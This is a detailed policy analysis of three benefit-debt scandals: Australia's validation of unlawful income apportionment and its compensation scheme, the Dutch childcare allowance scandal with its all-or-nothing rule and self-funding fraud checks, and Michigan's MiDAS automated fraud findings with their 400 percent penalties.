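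Services Australia paused a further group of debts in April 2024. By 2025 the pauses covered about 148,000 debts worth A$1.1 billion, along with 16,000 formal reviews and 6,000 requests for an explanation. People told the agency that an unresolved debt had hurt their chances of getting a loan or a job.

In July 2025 the Federal Court accepted the department's preferred way of recalculating the debts, which did not spread income across fortnights. The government now had a lawful method but did not want to apply it to millions of old files. It introduced a validation bill on 4 September.

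### The six options

The department's analysis compared six options. Its cost figures cover the time and effort of individuals, employers, banks and community organisations, but not the government's own spending. The last two rows of the table include the cost of validation.

| Option | Debts covered | Cost over ten years | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 160,000 debts and reviews stay paused | No added cost | Indefinite |
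| Waive all | 5.5 million | A$18.2m saved | Many years |
| Recalculate all | 5.5 million | A$1,422m | Many years, with about two months for each debt |
| Validate | 5.5 million | A$2.8m | As soon as parliament acts |
| Validate, and waive up to A$200 of each paused debt | 5.5 million validated, 160,000 partly waived | A$0.8m saved | Fairly quick |
| Validate, and pay compensation to those who apply | 5.5 million validated, 1.6 million expected in claims | A$58.7m | Claims processed by June 2029 |

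The saving from a full waiver is misleading on its own, because the government would have had to refund about A$4 billion that people had already repaid. The department also estimated that doing nothing would cause harm worth A$196 million a year, assuming that each paused case lowered someone's quality of life by half a percent.

Senior officials scored every option on how fair and fast it would be for each affected group. Validation with compensation came first with 2 points, and the other two forms of validation scored 1 each. A full waiver scored −1, doing nothing −3 and recalculation −8. In its official assessment of this work, *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), the Office of Impact Analysis rated it "adequate" and wanted costs and benefits measured in more detail. Only one point separated the top three options, so their ranking depended heavily on the officials'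 judgement.

The list also left out the full waiver of current debts that Economic Justice Australia, a welfare rights organisation, wanted. The department tested only a waiver of up to A$200 for people with current debts. It also did not test recalculation only for people who asked for it, which would have avoided reopening the files of millions who had no complaint.

### What the law of December 2025 does

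Parliament passed the bill, and its main provisions took effect on 5 December 2025. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025), a past decision is not invalid merely because staff used apportionment, but a person can still argue that the agency got the amount of income wrong. The Act also lets staff use apportionment in new decisions about periods before December 2020 when they cannot tell in which fortnight the person earned the money. This displaced the method the Federal Court had accepted less than five months earlier.

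Two limits reduce the Act's reach. People keep any claim they already had under the general law (law developed by judges, not the social security statutes) and can bring it in the Federal Court. The Act also does not validate income averaging under Robodebt, and it lists each version of that program by name and date. The Parliamentary Library notes that some people answered a Robodebt letter by sending in payslips, and that staff probably used apportionment to calculate many of their debts. About 202,000 members of the Robodebt class action were ineligible for its settlement because their debts were based on such evidence. The Library found it unclear whether the Robodebt exclusion covers them.

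Compensation depends on the size of the original debt, as Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets out:

| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under A$200 | The full debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

Someone with five debts of A$300 can receive A$1,000, while someone with a single debt of A$15,000 gets A$600. Most payments exceed the typical error in the sample, and they also go to people whose debts had been set too low. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up all claims against the government over the use of apportionment to calculate that debt. The payment does not cancel the debt, and the government planned to resume collecting paused debts.

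The scheme covers debts for periods from 20 September 2003, when a change in the law made apportionment clearly unlawful for most payments. People with older debts receive nothing, even though the government accepts that the method was generally unlawful before then too. People convicted of fraud over a debt also cannot receive a payment for it. Services Australia reasons that a wrong amount does not remove the intent to defraud. Anderson objected that prosecutors must prove every material fact, and that courts may have convicted people of receiving sums they never received. In November 2023, two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still serving prison sentences.

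Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, with a possible one-year extension in special circumstances. The department expected about 900,000 people to apply. By early September 2026 Services Australia had begun sending decisions, but its page on the scheme gives no figures for applications or payments.

The Act also raised the limit below which the government must waive a welfare debt, from A$200 to A$250, with effect from 20 March 2026. The limit now rises with inflation. The Act removed an exception that had allowed the agency to pursue debts of A$50 or more if it could deduct them from a person's benefit. A separate one-off waiver cleared small potential debts that the agency had recorded but not yet investigated. The government expected these changes to remove about 1.2 million cases from the backlog. They apply to small debts whether or not apportionment played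 any part. The government put the cost of the whole bill at A$286.4 million over four years.

### Whether validation was justified

The practical argument for validating the past errors is that recalculating the debts would cost more than the estimated overcharges. Services Australia says recalculating a debt takes 7.5 hours if it is simple and 30 hours if it is complex. Even if every affected debt were simple, the work would take about 26 million hours. At A$85 an hour, the rate the department uses for business labour, that comes to A$2.2 billion, or about five times the estimated overcharges. If every debt were complex, the cost would be A$8.9 billion, twice the face value of all the debts.

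Spending the money would not produce accurate answers either. The average debt is 19 years old, some employers no longer exist, and a third of the sampled cases lacked the evidence needed for a recalculation. Nearly a third of the debts that staff could recalculate increased. In more than 90 percent of the recalculated cases the person still owed something, which counted against the simpler option of a full refund.

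Critics answer that difficulty does not entitle a government to excuse itself from its own law. Anglicare Australia, a network of charities, argued that validation "denies people the chance to have their cases properly considered". Anderson had suggested in 2023 that a large-scale waiver might be fairest. When the department replied that this would be unfair to people with other debts, Anderson pointed out that those people had not suffered from an agency's failure to follow the law. The Parliamentary Library noted that the bill's explanatory memorandum contained no justification for making it retrospective, though a separate human rights statement defended it as proportionate.

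Requiring people to apply also benefits the government. Like the manufacturer in Ben-Shahar's model, it saves money on every victim who never claims. The department forecast that fewer than a third of the 3 million people would apply. Many of the others may not know they ever had an affected debt.

Operators may also learn from validation that delay benefits them, since records disappear while a problem goes unresolved and correction then becomes too expensive. The apportionment case only partly supports this. Most of the debts were already old in 2021, so prompt action would not have made mass recalculation cheap. But delay let the agency keep collecting until October 2023, and because of validation it does not have to return that money on the ground that apportionment was unlawful.

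### The child support bill of 2026

A dispute over child support is better evidence that an agency may wait for parliament to make its errors lawful. Australian policy is that a parent who provides less than 35 percent of a child's care should not receive child support. Amendments in 2018 accidentally entitled some of these parents to payments during gaps in the official record of who was caring for the child. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.1) Bill 2026* (2026), Services Australia discovered the problem in February 2019 and carried on as if the law had not changed, because it thought people would see the legal result as unfair.

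Agencies made four attempts between 2019 and 2025 to prepare a correction, but none reached parliament. Services Australia did not tell its own minister that it was disregarding the law until September 2025. The issue may have affected 16,600 parents, with an average of A$560 owing in each case. In January 2026 the Ombudsman condemned the agency for knowingly breaking the law for six years.

The government introduced a bill on 5 February 2026 to change the rule and validate the past decisions. It would also validate a long-standing practice of starting some new child support assessments a month late. Unlike the apportionment law, it offers no compensation. The opposition did not oppose the bill, which was still before parliament when the Library published its digest in early 2026.

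Officials believed that the policy was right and the statute was a mistake, and they expected parliament to agree eventually. Profit does not explain the agency's conduct, because the money would have passed from one parent to the other and the treasury had nothing to gain. By November 2025 Services Australia had registered 144 issues of possible legal non-compliance across its programs. It had marked 16 as needing new legislation, and the practice was continuing in 12 of those.

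## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: fraud control that had to pay for itself

The Dutch government subsidises childcare through an allowance that depends on parents' income. For about ten years, the tax authority took back a whole year's allowance from parents who had made small mistakes, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2014, it also had to recover the cost of extra checks by paying out less in benefits. The authority dropped this all-or-nothing rule in late 2019, and the government is still compensating the parents.

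Two parliamentary inquiries examined what happened. The first committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 and published *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020) a month later. The second held 40 hearings in 2023 on fraud policy across the government and published *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "blind to people and justice"; House of Representatives, 2024).

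### Pay first, check later

The allowance dates from 2005. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the rules and held the budget. The benefits office of the tax authority, which is part of the Ministry of Finance, paid parents and reclaimed overpayments. The process worked like this:

1. Parents estimated their income and hours of childcare for the coming year.
2. The office paid an advance based on that estimate, at first without checking it.
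3. Parents paid the childcare provider, adding a personal contribution that depended on their income.
4. The office later compared the estimate with the actual income, hours and costs, and paid or reclaimed the difference.

Until 2011 the office had such poor software that the final check sometimes came five years after the payment.

Honest parents could run up large debts under this design. Maaike van Tuyll, the childcare director at Social Affairs, testified that a parent who misjudged the hours by 30 minutes a day could be off by €1,200 by the end of the year. About 15 percent of parents faced high repayment demands even though they had met every condition. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they tended to owe the most.

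The Council of State, which advises on new laws and is the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause in 2004. The cabinet left it out because it wanted the office to run like a machine, and exceptions would have slowed it down.

### How other people's fraud became the parents' debt

Childminding agencies, which arrange care in private homes, were among the first to exploit the advance payments. Some offered "free" childcare, in which parents collected the allowance but paid nothing themselves. The best-known agency was De Appelbloesem, whose owner committed fraud. Officials doubted that all the parents knew the arrangement was illegal.

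In November 2010 parliament considered, and later passed, a motion asking the government to reclaim the money from the fraudsters and spare parents who had acted in good faith. The government replied in January 2011 that the law made each applicant responsible. It said parents could sue the agency, De Appelbloesem, if it had misled them, but the agency had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

The policy hardened after journalists exposed a different fraud in the spring of 2013. A Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The gang had not targeted the childcare allowance, but Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, promised stricter checks on all benefits. In August, senior tax officials set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue "facilitators", people who organise fraud for others.

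When the team suspected an agency, it passed its findings to the benefits office. The office could then stop the allowance of every parent who used the agency and ask each of them to prove they were entitled to it. According to the 2020 House of Representatives committee, these investigations hardly ever led to a prosecution, but parents often lost their allowances.

The CAF 11 case, which eventually exposed the practice, involved an agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014 officials decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. The team did not check the agency's own records until late May, and investigators and prosecutors then concluded there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim. The office still confirmed almost all the terminations and demanded repayment for 2012 to 2014.

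Social Affairs also used parents to pressure agencies. In early 2014 its minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved a project to drive bad agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents with faulty paperwork. The project's planners knew that about 80 percent of agencies often had no timesheets, so they could expect to find errors almost everywhere. Asscher later testified that he had not realised parents would bear the cost.

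### The all-or-nothing rule

In 2009, while investigating the agencies, the benefits office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, how to treat parents who had paid no contribution. He recommended assessing each case and lowering the allowance, though he considered it "arguable" that the office could set it at zero. The office chose zero, although no law explicitly required this. It later applied the same rule to missing signatures and other administrative errors.

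In a 2018 case, the Council of State ruled that a parent who had left €190 of a €17,062 childcare bill unpaid had no right to any allowance. The table compares that outcome with the proportionate rule the government adopted in December 2019. The bill and the shortfall come from the case, but the €15,000 advance is invented.

| | All or nothing | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill | €17,062 | €17,062 |
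| Amount the parent paid | €16,872 | €16,872 |
| Allowance paid in advance | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Final allowance | €0 | €14,833 |
| Parent must repay | €15,000 | €167 |

Some debts were far larger. In the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the second inquiry, gives the example of a letter demanding €125,000 within a short time.

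Parents who could not pay could normally ask for a payment plan based on their means, with no further instalments after two years. The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt arose from "malice or gross negligence". It then demanded the whole sum in 24 monthly instalments, or €625 a month in the example. If the parent fell behind, it could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

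Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied this label to roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later sample suggested that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. The all-or-nothing rule made the label more likely because it turned trivial shortfalls into annual debts above €1,500, and until mid-2016 officials looked for malice or gross negligence in any debt of that size.

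### The 80/20 assumption and the risk model

The office stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents based on a guess about how many were guilty. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the tax authority's managing director, described the clients of suspect agencies as 80 percent "bad" and 20 percent "good". He later testified that he had no particular evidence for the figures and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach anyway. Officials agreed to tell politicians about the problem, and the item stayed on their list for a long time before it disappeared. Veld testified that he had told politicians several times that the innocent would suffer with the guilty, but the committee could not establish whether he had mentioned the 80/20 assumption.

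Even if the guess was right, stopping the allowances of the 302 Dadim parents would have hit about 60 innocent families. The guess was also hard to disprove, because who counted as "bad" depended on the all-or-nothing rule. At De Parel, another childcare organisation, officials calculated that 87 percent of the parents had no entitlement even after the office had assessed their objections. But a parent could lose the entire entitlement by leaving part of a bill unpaid, so the percentage reflects the strictness of the rule as well as the amount of fraud.

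The office also used a risk model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to select individual applications for staff to check by hand. Staff could ask for more documents. Dutch citizenship was one of the model's several dozen indicators. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory and had lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

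Biased selection can do serious harm even when a person makes the final decision. Suppose two groups of parents make the same paperwork mistakes, but a model selects one group for checks twice as often. Under an all-or-nothing rule, that group loses about twice as many allowances. If the office then trains the model on the results, the group will look even riskier. The 2024 House of Representatives committee found that this kind of checking across the benefits system had made certain groups more likely to be suspected, which violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

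However, the model only selected whom to check. The debts came from the repayment rule and the way staff applied it, so switching off the software would not have cancelled any of them.

### The business case

In the benefits office, the business case became an amount that staff had to earn back every year, rather than the usual argument that a project will be worth its cost.

On 28 May 2013 Maarten Camps, a senior official at Social Affairs, urged Veld to extend a €157 million enforcement programme from income tax to benefits. His ministry suggested a plan that would generate "extra money" from the allowances. By the end of the summer, the Ministry of Finance had prepared one with these terms:

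- The benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checks, including €16.5 million from the childcare budget of Social Affairs.
- The money allowed the office to add 100 full-time posts, starting in April 2014.
- The office had to recoup the €25 million every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly.

Gerard Blankestijn, who then ran the office, testified that the ministries wanted their money back and that he accounted for it in his regular progress reports. The arrangement also benefited the tax authority, which was going through large spending cuts. Veld said he would rather pay for extra work with extra revenue than by dismissing employees. The Dutch office had to earn back money it was already spending on staff, whereas Robodebt's booked savings were a forecast in a national budget.

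The all-or-nothing rule made the €25 million easier to reach. If each refusal saved €15,000, as in the earlier example, the office needed about 1,700 refusals a year. At €167 per parent, it would have needed about 150,000 corrections. In practice the savings came from several kinds of cases, which Blankestijn said included routine rejections, such as those of applicants who did not live in the Netherlands.

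The clearest evidence of pressure comes from December 2018, when Agaath Cleyndert, on her second day as Blankestijn's successor, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on checks to complete the business case. Some of the Dadim parents had already waited more than two years for an answer. The business case rewarded the office for refusing payments but not for correcting wrongful refusals.

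In 2019 the government set up an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, which condemned the arrangement. At the 2020 hearings, a member of parliament quoted the committee as calling the business case an "entirely inappropriate incentive" that had led to "a form of moral corruption".

Weekers replied that he had known about the business case but not about how the office would meet it. He saw nothing wrong with the idea as long as nobody treated it as a target, but agreed that it was a perverse incentive if Donner's account was right. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, also accepted business cases but thought hard targets unwise. He conceded that the ministries' plans sounded almost like a target, with an organisation having to cover any shortfall from the rest of its budget. Rutte had chaired the ministerial committee that confirmed in 2013 that new anti-fraud measures should rest on business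 cases. Blankestijn objected to the popular name, "fraud business case", because in his view the money came from regular checks.

Anyone who gives these replies concedes most of the criticism. A business case differs from a target only if the organisation can miss the figure without consequences, and in its fifth year this business case still took priority over parents' objections.

Several witnesses denied that there had been a financial incentive, but they were discussing a separate 2013 fraud law, which the government also expected to raise €25 million a year from the childcare allowance. Asscher said that the cabinet had much bigger problems at the time than €25 million. The sum was indeed small, at about 1 percent of a childcare allowance budget of some €2.5 billion, but the same amount mattered much more to an office that depended on it for 100 posts.

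The 2020 committee mentioned targets as one of many causes and put more emphasis on divided responsibilities and the political mood. The 2024 House of Representatives committee gave the money more weight, concluding that the proceeds gave agencies a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

The office adopted the all-or-nothing rule about four years before the business case, so the business case cannot have created it. The office's managers also tried to soften the rule after the business case was made. In September 2014, five months after the first new posts, they decided to allow proportionate awards to parents who had paid part of their contribution. Managers who cared only about the €25 million would have had no reason to do that. The money helps to explain why the office checked so intensively and left objections waiting, but other people kept the rule in place.

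### Why the approach lasted until 2019

The courts made the rule much harder to abandon. In late 2012 Weekers wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions from the De Appelbloesem parents. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery in one of the cases. His officials then told him he had no other legal option, and he gave way.

The benefits office had sought such rulings to confirm its approach. Legal scholars disagree about whether judges would have accepted a gentler approach. Professor Marseille testified that he was convinced they would have, while Professor Zijlstra, who reviewed the rulings for the 2020 committee, thought it conceivable but unlikely. The office never tested this. The court adopted a proportionate reading in 2019 without any change in the statute, which suggests the law had allowed more leniency than officials assumed.

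Two ministries also shared responsibility for the rule. In November 2014 Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, wrote on a memo that he wondered why parents had to repay everything and not just the missing contribution. His officials proposed a rule change to Social Affairs, and he promised to call Asscher, its minister, if it refused. It refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes and he never made the call. Asscher testified that his own officials had never shown him the proposal.

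Wiebes raised the matter again a year later. Officials who had worked on the De Parel case responded with what he called an "appalling stream of vitriol" about the parents, and he left the meeting convinced that the parents were malicious. Ministers heard about the rule mostly through fraud cases like this one, which made leniency look like weakness.

Social Affairs was meanwhile working on a larger reform. In September 2014 Asscher announced a plan to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would no longer receive large advances they might have to repay. The plan gave the ministry a reason to leave the existing rule alone. By September 2016 about 20,000 parents had childcare debts they could not pay off in the normal way, and Asscher admitted at the hearings that the new system would not have helped them.

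The tax authority had told Social Affairs that it would gladly hand the allowance to another agency, but in late 2017 it offered to improve the existing system instead. Menno Snel, the new state secretary for finance, told Tamara van Ark, his counterpart at Social Affairs, that he would like to keep the allowance. Her officials still favoured direct payment, as did the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, but she abandoned the plan in April 2018. The top official at Social Affairs testified that the risk of a large computer project mattered most and that money was not decisive. That testimony is closer to Pierson's account of switching costs than to an explanation based on profit.

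By then, the benefits office had also disregarded a warning from one of its own lawyers. In March 2017 the Council of State found that the office had broken the rules when it stopped an allowance in the Dadim case. Five days later Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal standards at the office, wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Managers discussed how to proceed but did not follow her advice, and parliament did not receive her full memo until December 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in August 2017. Ministers treated Dadim as an isolated case because officials assured them that the office had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016.

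In June 2019 Snel accepted that the office had wronged the Dadim parents, and he wanted to pay them. The State Advocate warned that a payment could set a precedent for parents in similar cases and advised him to wait for Donner's committee. In August officials reported that investigations of other agencies had affected 8,405 parents, of whom 4,527 still had tax or benefit debts. They advised Snel not to suspend collection, partly because a suspension might suggest that those cases had gone wrong too, and they also mentioned the loss of revenue. Snel followed the advice until November, when he suspended collection for everyone under pressure from parliament.

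The August advice closely resembles the calculation in Ben-Shahar's model of product recalls, in which stopping is expensive because it alerts earlier victims. The 2020 committee found that the unknown cost of paying everyone who might claim later had held up the Dadim parents' compensation, rather than the immediate cost of paying the parents themselves.

On 9 October 2019, Snel and Van Ark decided to develop a proportionate rule. Two weeks later the Council of State reversed its earlier rulings, and the new rule took effect in December.

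### Compensation since 2020

When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate parents more widely, it expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). By October 2026, about 70,000 people had come forward and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports. The budget is approaching €12 billion, though the government has not yet spent all of it. Under the business case, six full years of fraud control would have brought in €150 million, about an eightieth of that budget.

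Palmen, whose warning the managers had ignored, is now the state secretary in charge of the operation. Her staff have finished almost all the full assessments of individual cases, according to a government progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work involves further damages, such as harm to health, and thousands of objections.

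Parents can claim further damages from the government or through an independent foundation. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to settle at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Palmen is holding to that date, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss it and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Municipalities will keep supporting families until 2030.

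The rules are still changing too. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that a bill the cabinet sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for municipalities and parents. The state's liability may also grow. In a judgment published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling.

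Some of the compensation probably went to parents who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven people close to the operation, reported that this was true of at least 20,000 of the recognised parents. At €30,000 or more each, they would have received at least €600 million. According to NL Times, the government recognised these parents because it believed the tax authority had stopped their allowances without first sending a letter, which would have denied them the chance to respond.

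Officials had warned from the start that records showed many of the letters had gone out, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. According to NRC's sources, the state secretaries responsible knew about the records but blocked their use because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It replied that it could not give a number without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because many people thought the records incomplete. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not ask for the money back and that the mistaken payments delayed help for real victims.

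The government has been slower to replace the allowance than to change the repayment rule. The Ministry of Social Affairs had hoped to scrap the allowance in 2018. In 2024 the House of Representatives committee was still urging politicians to have the courage to abolish the whole benefits system, and it warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted.

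## MiDAS: Michigan's unemployment fraud system and its penalty income

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, ran unemployment insurance in the US state of Michigan from October 2013 to November 2026. For the first 22 months it also issued findings of fraud, many of which no person had checked. Each finding carried a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. The penalties went into an account that paid for the Unemployment Insurance Agency's administration and later for job training. Fraud findings therefore brought in new money, whereas refusing parents' allowances in the Netherlands helped the benefits office recover a sum it had promised to save.

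The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015. Some of the people it had accused waited until 2024 for compensation, and the software stayed in service until 9 November 2026.

### Why the state automated its fraud findings

Michigan came out of the 2008 recession short of money. According to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state's unemployment insurance agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS, along with improving efficiency and reducing fraud.

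Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015), published while MiDAS was still making automatic fraud findings, reported that the Michigan Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, had also overstated the amount of fraud. The Chamber told legislators that people with jobs had fraudulently collected about $143 million in benefits in 2009. The legislature's nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency put fraud that year at about $25.9 million, or 0.7 percent of payments.

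Governor Rick Snyder approved the purchase of new software in 2011. The agency gave Fast Enterprises, a Colorado company, a $47 million contract to build MiDAS and paid SAS $14 million for accompanying fraud detection software. It also cut its staff by about a third. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the hundreds of people who left included employees who had investigated fraud claims.

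### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

The agency had not published its detection rules by 2020, but lawyers and court documents gave Undark a fairly clear picture of the process:

1. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, going back as far as six years.
2. Where the records differed, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed 10 days for a reply.
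3. If the claimant did not reply, or gave certain answers, the software recorded fraud.
4. The agency sent a letter demanding the benefits, a penalty and interest. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. After that, the agency began taking money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

Many mismatches came from "income spreading", the same error as Robodebt's income averaging but over a quarter instead of a year. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in the first quarter of 2014, all of it before he lost his job in early February. The software spread that sum evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, at $723.62 a week, so he appeared to have worked while claiming benefits.

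Harmless bookkeeping differences could also lead to fraud findings. Northern Express (2025) describes a part-time worker who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as each week's income. Her employer reported the actual amount for each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. If a worker and an employer disagreed about why a job had ended, the software treated the employer's version as correct. This led to a fraud charge against Carmelita Colvin, a cleaner, which a judge dismissed nearly six years later, after her employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts.

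Claimants could also incriminate themselves by answering the questions honestly. On one form, they had to say why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. A lawyer for the accused told Bridge Magazine that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" automatically received a fraud finding. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals ruling, confirms that certain multiple-choice answers, or failing to return the questionnaire, led to a fraud finding.

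Most people had no reason to check the online account once their benefits ended. The letter often went to an old address because the claim could be years old. People who phoned rarely got through. The state auditor found that about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. After 30 days the finding became final. *Automated Stategraft*, a 2024 case study by Kohl, a law professor who had represented some of the accused, reports that the agency enforced this limit even against people who had never received the letter.

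Appealing on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman, later the lead plaintiff in a class action, protested within the time limit when the agency demanded $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. It later reviewed his evidence, cancelled the finding that September and returned the money.

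### The penalty and the account that received it

Michigan's penalty for unemployment fraud was 400 percent, which Kohl describes as by far the highest in the country. A person who had received $10,000 in benefits had to repay it with a $40,000 penalty, for a total of $50,000 before interest.

According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, repaid benefits returned to the trust fund that supports unemployed workers. Penalties and interest went into a separate Penalty and Interest Account. If the person in this example paid in full, the trust fund would recover its $10,000 and the account would gain $40,000 plus interest.

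*Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for the legislature, covers the account's finances. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Year to 30 September | Revenue | Spending | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2013 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2014 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
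| 2016 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2017 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |
| 2018 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

According to the table, the account already held $35.1 million when MiDAS started, and the balance rose by about $28 million in the system's first year. This contradicts Kohl, who writes that the account grew from $3 million to more than $69 million a year after MiDAS began. The $3 million balance dates from September 2011, two years before the launch. The balance rose in the first year mostly because the state was spending so little of it, while revenue rose by only 10 percent. Revenue grew much more in the following two years, and the balance peaked at $160.1 million in September 2018.

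Nobody has established how much of the money came from false accusations. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers who pay their unemployment contributions late. The League attributed the growth largely to wrongful findings, but Gielczyk says their share is unknown.

As a rough indication of scale, Michigan refunded $20.8 million after reviewing the cases, equal to about 15 percent of the account's revenue from October 2013 to September 2016. The true share could be higher, because the review did not refund people whose findings the state upheld, or lower, because the refunds probably include repaid benefits that never entered the account. Many of the accused had paid nothing. The agency owed refunds in only 13 percent of one batch of reversed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing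 insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

### What the legislature did with the money

Until 2015 the account could pay only for the agency's own administration. As the balance grew, the legislature allowed the money to be spent on workforce training as well, from 1 October 2015. In the four budgets from 2015–16 to 2018–19, about $108 million from the account went to a single training programme, later called Going Pro.

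Some of the money replaced ordinary state funding. A law that took effect in January 2017 moved $10 million from the account into the general fund, which pays for most state services. The budgets for 2016–17 and 2017–18 used another $19.5 million from the account for programmes the general fund had supported. By 2018–19 the legislature had budgeted to take $71.8 million out of the account in a year when Gielczyk expected $36 million to come in.

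The League argued in 2017 that the state should use the surplus only to repay the wrongly accused, and warned that spending penalties on public programmes creates "a perverse incentive to collect as much in penalties as possible". The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936) requires the agency to refund wrongly collected penalties from this account, so refunds and training programmes were competing for the same money. In 2019 a Democratic legislator proposed requiring the account to hold enough to repay everyone the computer had wrongly accused. MichiganVotes' *2019 House Bill 4900* (2019) shows that the bill went to a committee.

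### What the error figures count

Accounts of MiDAS often mix up figures that measure different things. Most of these figures come from two reviews by the agency. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports the first review, and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports the second. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a figure for appeals.

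| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | 20,965 false findings out of 22,427 that the software had made alone | Michigan Building Trades |
| 20,000 | The same 20,965 false findings, rounded down | Michigan Building Trades |
| 44 percent | False findings in a set of cases that staff had also reviewed to some extent | Undark |
| 92 percent | Appeals in which the fraud finding did not survive | Open Minds |
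| 40,000 | People in about 50,000 cases under review in May 2017, whether or not the finding was right | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| 60,000 | 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, involving 49,910 people | MIRS News Service |

Kohl applies the 93 percent error rate to all 60,000 findings, which would make more than 55,000 of them false. But WKAR (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70 percent. State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) also uses the number 40,000, but for residents whose findings the agency had reversed.

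The agency reversed some fraud findings without proof that the person was innocent. Income spreading accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in the batch the agency described in May 2017. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the method by then, so the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often did not do. For many people, the state could no longer tell whether they had been overpaid, so it had no grounds to accuse them of fraud.

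### The suspension of 2015 and the review of old findings

Warnings began within about a year of the launch. Steve Gray, who then ran a legal clinic for unemployment claimants at the University of Michigan, told Bridge Magazine that agency staff had come to him in 2014 because they were making no progress inside the agency. Lawyers filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and Gray wrote to the US Department of Labor the same year. That August, the agency switched off the automatic findings and returned the decisions to trained staff.

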